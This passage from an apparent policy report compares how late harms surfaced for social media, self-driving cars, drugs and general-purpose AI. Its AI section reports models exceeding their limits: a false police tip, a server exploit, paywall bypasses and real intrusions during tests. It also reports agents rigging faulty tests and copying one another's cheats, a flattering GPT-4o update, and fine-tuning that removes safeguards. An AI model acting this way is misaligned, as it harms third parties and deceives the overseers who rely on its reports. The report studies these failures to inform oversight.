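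Australia's age limit took effect eight years after Twenge's warning and four years after the 2021 leak. The American settlement came almost nine years after the warning and five years after the leak. Someone who was 13 when Instagram opened turned 29 in 2026. If the harm is real, most of the teenagers exposed during the apps' fastest growth had become adults before the age limit or the settlement.

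### Cars with no exam to pass

Automated driving also began under a permissive federal default. Car makers certify these vehicles themselves, like any others, but no federal standard covers how well the software drives. NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and states may require their own permits.

Automated driving products differ in who is supposed to watch the road. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A robotaxi from Waymo or Cruise carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

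State rules affected where Uber tested its automated cars. In December 2016 it began testing them in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor publicly welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly changed how it classified her because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

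Arizona responded quickly, suspending Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death, but there had been earlier signs of trouble. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in automated mode over the previous 18 months, though in most of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Five days before the death, a manager had warned executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents. The safety board listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors in the fatal crash.

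### The order to report crashes

Before 2021, NHTSA had no reliable way to learn of crashes involving automated driving. Its timely information was limited and varied from one company to another, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes in which an automated system had been active in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had to report the most serious ones within a day of learning of them.

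The reports don't give crash rates because companies don't have to say how many miles their cars drove. Cars that automatically send data to the manufacturer produce more reports than cars that don't, and NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they need not report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car had to be towed. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel said the change would let companies develop faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process". The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* found that the order's basic structure had survived. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years. Leaving out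 minor crashes saves work, but they are the most frequent crashes and can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco under California permits. In August 2023, the state let it charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. A week later, after one of its robotaxis collided with a fire engine, the motor vehicle department had Cruise cut its fleet by half.

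On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about twenty feet. California officials said Cruise at first showed them the video only up to the initial stop. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play it all over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

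California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The duty to report gave officials a written account to compare with the video and a legal basis for punishing the omission, though it did not make Cruise candid.

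### Why the Tesla recall took six years

Tesla released automatic steering in October 2015. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect.

In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use it on unsuitable roads, and it urged Tesla to limit both. The board can only recommend changes, and NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, did not open another broad investigation until August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023, more than six years after the board's warning.

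The recall remedy was an over-the-air software update that made alerts more frequent. Owners didn't have to bring their cars to a garage, which many owners of recalled cars never do. But they had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a role. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

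Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, also needs a supervising driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into it in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility, and another in October 2025 over reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The second investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles.

Autopilot crashes are as visible as robotaxi crashes, but the response to them took years, partly because each one could look like a careless driver's fault. Showing that a design encourages carelessness requires data on many comparable crashes, and nobody had to report them until 2021.

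### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It tested with safety drivers for years before opening fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. It then expanded city by city.

Waymo's safety record is good. A peer-reviewed paper by the company's own researchers found that over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the company had reached 127 million miles and put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 91 percent. A separate analysis with the insurer Swiss Re found about 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

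Deaths are too rare for these distances to show whether automated cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. When researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied the question in 2016, the US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the US rate per mile).

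Expansion has also revealed new faults. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, though nobody was hurt. Austin's school district had recorded some of the violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Waymo needed permits in California but not in Arizona, and it expanded carefully in both, so its record is better evidence about the company than about either state's rules. Uber had the same freedom in Arizona and misused it.

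### Why crashes were easier to act on

| Product | Launch | First credible warning | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Australia | October 2010 | November 2017 (disputed) | Minimum age, December 2025 |
| Instagram, United States | October 2010 | November 2017 (disputed) | Proposed settlement, August 2026 |
| Uber test cars, Arizona | December 2016 | Fatal crash, March 2018 | Suspension, March 2018 |
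| Cruise driverless cars, California | 2022 (public rides) | Dragging crash, October 2023 | Suspension, October 2023 |
| Tesla Autopilot | October 2015 | Safety board report, September 2017 | Recall, December 2023 |

An automated car's crash has a time, a place and usually a police report. Investigators can reconstruct what the software did and compare a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. Depression develops slowly and has many causes, so a doctor who treats a depressed teenager cannot tell whether Instagram contributed. Up to 95 percent of American teenagers use social media, which leaves researchers few non-users to compare them with, and those few are unusual in other ways.

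States could also suspend Uber and Cruise without proving that automated cars were dangerous in general. The suspensions took a few hundred vehicles off the road, and most residents barely noticed. Suspending Instagram would have disrupted how millions of teenagers kept in touch with their friends, so officials wanted much stronger evidence before they acted.

Some of the difference comes from law rather than the harms themselves. Nobody made platforms report signs of harm the way NHTSA made car companies report crashes. The Meta settlement would give an independent auditor access to internal data, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta also promised to share data from consenting users with a new research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach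 multibillion-dollar settlement*. That would help outside researchers, although teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

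## Did regimes that require permission first do better?

Medicines are a good test of requiring permission first, because a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed trials in people and approved it. If late harms came mainly from permissive rules, approved drugs should cause few of them.

### How often approved drugs cause trouble later

In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues traced what had happened to all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and formal FDA safety communications. Over a median of almost 12 years, 32 percent of the medicines had at least one of these, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

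Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases doctors could keep prescribing the drug, with better information about its dangers. *How safe are new drugs?*, a Canadian study, found more withdrawals. Of 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009, 22 later left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons.

In Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. This includes both the detection lag and the response lag, because it runs until the FDA or the company acts. Binding rules for Chinese peer-to-peer lenders took about nine years from launch, the Autopilot recall eight and the worldwide hip recall seven. The comparison makes drug regulation look somewhat better than it should, since the study counts safety communications, which are not binding, and the other cases are well known partly because they went badly.

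Later events were more common among biologics (medicines made from living cells), psychiatric drugs and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. The rate was 60 percent for psychiatric drugs and 21.4 percent for cancer and blood drugs, Fricker reported for the cancer news site ecancer. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events, so speed alone does not explain the pattern. Reviewers may hurry as a deadline approaches, or difficult drugs may take until the deadline to review.

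Events were also more common after accelerated approval, which lets the FDA accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company gathers firmer proof. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69 percent of them, after a median of 2.2 years. The study also counted ordinary new label warnings, so its figure is not comparable with Downing's 32 percent.

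### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx shows how an approval process can miss a common and deadly harm. The FDA approved it for arthritis in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in late 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in the original trials, which showed no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

Merck, the maker of Vioxx, then ran a trial called VIGOR on about 8,000 patients to see whether the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The FDA received the results in June 2000. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that about 0.5 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, according to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*. VIGOR could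 not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Kweder said that a placebo would have left people with severe arthritis without pain relief.

Detecting the heart risk of Vioxx took only about 13 months, but the response took much longer. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the risk and advised against long-term use of the highest dose. The agency also helped fund a study of patient records from Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. The study began in 2001, and its findings were presented in August 2004. Merck withdrew Vioxx the next month, after the APPROVe trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug than among those taking a placebo.

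Merck itself decided to withdraw Vioxx, more than four years after the VIGOR results. The FDA could have tried to revoke the drug's approval, but it couldn't order changes to a drug's label until Congress gave it that power in 2007. More than 80 million people worldwide had taken Vioxx before the withdrawal. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used the Kaiser records to estimate that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Other FDA officials disputed the method.

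### Why the trials missed it

Most of the trials behind the approvals in Downing's sample had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. Vioxx was tested on more patients. By the 3/p rule, a group of 5,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one person affected by a harm that strikes one user in 1,700. But older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway, so a single case would not have implicated the drug, and researchers had to detect a higher rate of heart attacks among its users.

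*Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports that patients on Vioxx in the APPROVe trial had 1.5 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) By the standard formula, a trial would need about 3,400 people on the drug and 3,400 on placebo, each followed for a year, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A six-month trial would need twice as many people, even if the risk began with the first pill. In APPROVe, the difference became clear only after 18 months.

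Regulators also rely on doctors and patients to report side effects once a drug is on sale. This works badly for heart attacks, because when a 74-year-old has one, the doctor seldom suspects a painkiller.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger sooner. One method took patients who had had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure and compared their Vioxx use in the three months beforehand with their use in earlier periods. With only the first two years of data, this method linked Vioxx to an almost fourfold increase in risk. A second method, which compared patients with similar people who had stayed well, gave a clear result after three years and showed an increase of only 46 percent.

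The fourfold figure is probably too high. Vioxx use was growing quickly in those years, so patients were more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, regardless of its effect on their hearts. The records would not have given the first warning, since VIGOR's results arrived after 13 months, but they could have cast doubt on Merck's explanation by 2001 or 2002, because neither comparison depended on naproxen.

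### Thalidomide

Requiring approval before sale did keep thalidomide off the US market. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. West Germany had no law requiring proof of a drug's safety before sale, whereas the United States had required it since 1938. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the FDA gave the application to a new medical officer, Frances Kelsey.

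Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the company's evidence "looked more like testimonials rather than scientific evidence." According to BBVA OpenMind, Kelsey was also concerned about a published letter linking the drug to nerve damage, and she wanted data on its safety for the fetus. She still had not approved it in November 1961, when doctors abroad had linked it to severe birth defects and countries began to ban it.

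Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany but only 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). At West Germany's per-capita rate, the United States would have had about 8,000 cases.

The 17 American cases show a gap in the permission rule. Companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with little supervision. Richardson-Merrell sent out 2.5 million tablets, and doctors gave them to almost 20,000 patients, according to the website Famous Scientists.

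Kelsey's caution delayed the drug's approval, but the proof of harm came from countries where women were already taking it. If every country had waited, only tests before launch could have provided the evidence, and few companies then tested drugs on pregnant animals. A country that requires permission first can look safer than its own procedures would make it, because it learns from what happens to patients elsewhere.

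Most harms that approval prevents are much less famous. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because they don't work well enough. Some turn out to be unsafe, and nobody counts the patients who would have taken them.

### What waiting costs

*Deadly Overcaution*, from the think tank Competitive Enterprise Institute, points out that if a drug starts saving lives once it is approved, people must have died waiting for its approval.

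Attempts to count the deaths caused by delays in drug approval have had mixed results. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets. Wardell may still have been right about the type of drug, because safer beta blockers also prevent deaths after a heart attack.

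In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied American laws under which drug companies pay fees for faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. The estimate of harm relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases.

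Graham's lower figure for Vioxx was 88,000 cases. If 44 percent were fatal, as his team assumed, and each death took 16.2 years of life, as Philipson's team assumed, about 627,000 years of life were lost to Vioxx alone, twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews had saved. However, a few more months of review would not have revealed the heart risk, so the faster reviews may have caused little of this loss.

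Philipson now argues that most of the delay has little to do with safety. He told Macias (2026), in *FDA delays cost Americans trillions and slow lifesaving drugs, new report says*, that the process takes about a decade, most of it spent on trials of effectiveness. Cutting those trials would bring drugs to patients sooner, but it would also remove a good deal of safety evidence. For example, researchers found the main danger of Vioxx through VIGOR and APPROVe, two trials designed to test its benefits.

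### Food irradiation and other false alarms

Caution can also hold back a technology that proves safe. Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill germs and insects. The FDA allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review of studies in which animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), report that the agency gave no further approvals until the early 1980s, after the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe.

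American officials estimated that the benefits would be more than twice the costs, and that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. The real loss was probably smaller, because many shoppers avoided irradiated food even when it was legal.

Hansen and Tickner consider the 1968 decision reasonable given the evidence at the time. Correcting it took about 15 years. The FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies in the 1980s and judged only five good enough to support a finding of safety on their own.

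Hansen and Tickner's chapter appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume had covered only hazards that authorities tackled too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

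| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Food irradiation |

Another false alarm was the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that was much rarer among unvaccinated people. A trial of a few thousand people could not have shown this risk, so the harm from the precaution appeared only after mass vaccination began.

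Critics think the study made false alarms look rarer than they are. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version classed uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, attacked the study's definition of a false alarm in an article for Cambridge Network. That definition excludes the MMR vaccine scare, for example, because no government restricted the vaccine, although many frightened parents refused it.

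False alarms make up 5 percent of the list now, but would make up 41 percent if all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless. Still, critics chose these examples, and at least a quarter of them probably involved real dangers, even allowing for some of Cox's doubts. The study cannot show how often precaution goes wrong in general, because it did not sample from all precautionary decisions. It also leaves out products that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much.

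### What approval adds

Requiring approval makes companies produce evidence before launch and lets a regulator refuse when the evidence is poor. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide at the FDA, needed only to find the application inadequate to keep the drug off the market, whereas the EPA had to prove that asbestos was dangerous in order to ban it.

The need for permission can also keep research going after launch. Merck ran the APPROVe trial to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, and it could not have marketed the drug for that purpose without FDA approval. Under a permissive default, Merck would have had less reason to pay for a three-year trial.

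Approval before sale cannot reveal harms that the trials were too short or too small to detect. Finding such harms still takes surveillance, such as Australia's hip registry, and a regulator able to act on the results. Where that follow-up is weak, approval can increase the damage, because doctors and patients take it as a sign that a drug is safe.

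## How do harms of general-purpose AI appear after release?

General-purpose AI models have no single declared use, and no developer can test every use in advance. People ask the same model to fix software, explain a contract or comfort them after a divorce. A drug company, by contrast, names the illness its drug is meant to treat, so trials can follow patients with that illness.

Good test results also don't show for certain how a model will behave in use. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, warned of an "evaluation gap." Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" on their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

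### Sudden abilities and overlooked ones

An emergent capability is an ability that a model's developer did not predict and that people discover during training or later, including after release. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 with a narrower meaning, an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones did much better. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, tests on today's model give little warning of what the next one will be able to do.

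In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must write a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic mostly turned into smooth curves. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods.

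Others think some of the jumps are real. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that partial credit can hide jumps that are still in the data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who ranked models by how well they predict text instead of by size. They found that some abilities appear only past a threshold, even with continuous scores. A third view is that larger models are simply better at learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as still contested.

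Schaeffer's argument offers only limited reassurance about safety. Someone who wants a model to break into a computer needs every step to work, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of the danger. The model's underlying gradual improvement helps people anticipate that danger only if someone measures it beforehand.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability need not have appeared suddenly, and may have gone unnoticed because nobody looked for it. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues experimented with a model that OpenAI was already selling. They raised its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent by putting the words "Let's think step by step" before its answers, without changing the model itself.

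Overlooked abilities are easier to deal with, at least in principle, than true jumps in ability between one model and the next. More testers with more time would find more of the overlooked abilities, but even careful testers could not detect a jump until they had the new model.

### What people add to a model

A developer tests a model with particular software and a particular budget, and other people later use it with better software and larger budgets. In 2024, researchers at Princeton asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real software bugs. It fixed 1.3 percent of them when a simple search supplied the relevant files, and 12.5 percent with agent software that let it open files, run commands and try again.

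Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed many such additions in 2023. Most helped as much as using five times the computing power in training would have, and they usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the training. Users can also let a model use more computing power on each answer. Computer Weekly's account of the safety report lists this among the past year's sources of progress.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can remove safeguards as well as add skills. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A company can inspect the fine-tuning data if it only sells access to its model, but not if it publishes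 the model for anyone to download.

A model can surprise even users who have not modified it. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) described asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, two days after its release, why a stray scrollbar had appeared on a web page. He left his desk and returned to find the model opening browser windows on his computer to look at the page, which he had not asked it to do and had thought impossible. Nothing went wrong, but an agent that finds its own way around obstacles is harder to test, because the tester has to guess what it will try.

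Users find new purposes too, from therapy to making sexualised images of real people.

### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Within two days users were posting examples of the new version praising absurd business plans and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the problem on 27 April. The company began restoring the old version the next day and finished in about 24 hours.

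OpenAI explained the failure in early May. It had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The model did well on the standard pre-release tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly off," but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it relied on the good results and released the model.

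Researchers at Anthropic had been publishing on flattery in AI models since 2022, so the problem was already known, but nobody looked for it here. The trial measured whether users were pleased, and flattery generally pleases people, so the trial could not detect the harm.

OpenAI's quick repair of its GPT-4o update is a good argument for permissive release, since no car maker could fix every car in a day. But the repair corrected only the update. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people protested at losing a model they had grown attached to, so the company restored it for paying customers within days. It remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

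### Chatbots and people in distress

The update that made the model flatter users was easy to notice because it changed everyone's conversations at once. The harm to people in mental distress took much longer to notice because it arises in private conversations and affects a small share of users.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in August 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. This was a forecast, and evidence that others could examine came in October 2024, when a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself that February, and the lawsuit reproduced some of his messages with a chatbot. The detection lag was about two years, counting from late 2022, when both Character.AI and ChatGPT opened to the public.

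In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which tests made up of short ones would miss.

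OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in a typical week, an estimated 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. By the 3/p rule, a trial would need about 4,300 users to be fairly sure of including at least one person from the first group in a given week, and the testers would still have to recognise that person.

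The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5 percent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. To learn whether chatbots worsen people's mental health, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and don't use them, as they did with Facebook. The chat logs in the lawsuits are better evidence of how a chatbot behaved than of what caused a death.

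OpenAI did not market ChatGPT as a therapist. A study of its use that OpenAI and outside economists published in September 2025 found that 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, which at 18 billion messages a week is almost 50 million a day. After the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI said it had learned that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

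### A false tip to the police

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The model's *System Card* (2025), which describes its testing, covers safeguards, misuse and behaviour when the model works on its own. On 18 July 2026, nine months after the release, Anthropic was running an automated exercise in which the model invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the witness form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

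Claude's instructions told it never to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid using forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked Claude's false homicide tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

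The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

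All of this happened in Anthropic's own tests and internal work, so it is only indirect evidence about customer use. But it shows that a developer with complete logs can take ten weeks to notice what its model did.

More serious incidents took longer to come to light. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator and noticed a batch the first search had missed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations then known to be affected had detected the intrusions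 themselves.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run AI agents in teams whose members read each other's work. A team can misbehave in ways that its members do not when they work alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to use special tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass it.

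When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. After the first round, 94 percent of agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

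Many agents still cheated after earlier cheating had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating attempts, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw it cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the code's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. The rejected code still showed agents a method that worked, which may be why they used it.

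Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This difference may exaggerate the influence of neighbours, because cheating was more common everywhere in later rounds. The experiments that planted a cheat in some records but not others are stronger evidence that agents copy cheating.

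When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, agents were more likely to cheat again within the same conversation if they had seen a cheat accepted (70 percent, compared with 32 percent otherwise).

Models also differed a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, so the percentages will not apply to ordinary work. The finding most likely to apply is that how a model behaves when tested alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

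OpenAI's internal agents communicated and collaborated before attacking Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Such interactions could become common. Nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, according to the upper estimate in Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*.

### How much can developers predict and watch?

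Many researchers think this view is too pessimistic, because overall progress in AI has been fairly regular. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used the results of models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power to predict GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks that leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People who follow these trends have some warning of what the next models will be able to do.

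Trends of this kind are useful for deciding when to start looking for an ability, but much less useful for anticipating late harms. No trend in programming scores would have led anyone to expect that a model's flattery would persuade people to stop taking their medicine, and the relevant scores in that case looked good.

Supporters of early release also point out that developers can observe how their products are used, which asbestos makers and hip surgeons could not. After finding the January intrusion, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track and disclose misaligned behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months.

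| Case | Start | First noticed | Who noticed | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025 | April 2025 | Users | About 2 days |
| Chatbots and users in distress | Late 2022 | October 2024 | A bereaved mother | About 2 years |
| Claude's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic | About 7 months |
| False police tip | July 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days |

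These lags are short compared with those for asbestos or PFAS, in large part because companies keep full logs. But developers found only the cases that occurred in their own tests. In the cases that affected the public, users and a grieving family raised the alarm, even though the companies had records of the conversations. Logs help only if a company knows what to search for and wants to find it, and nobody else can search the logs of a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

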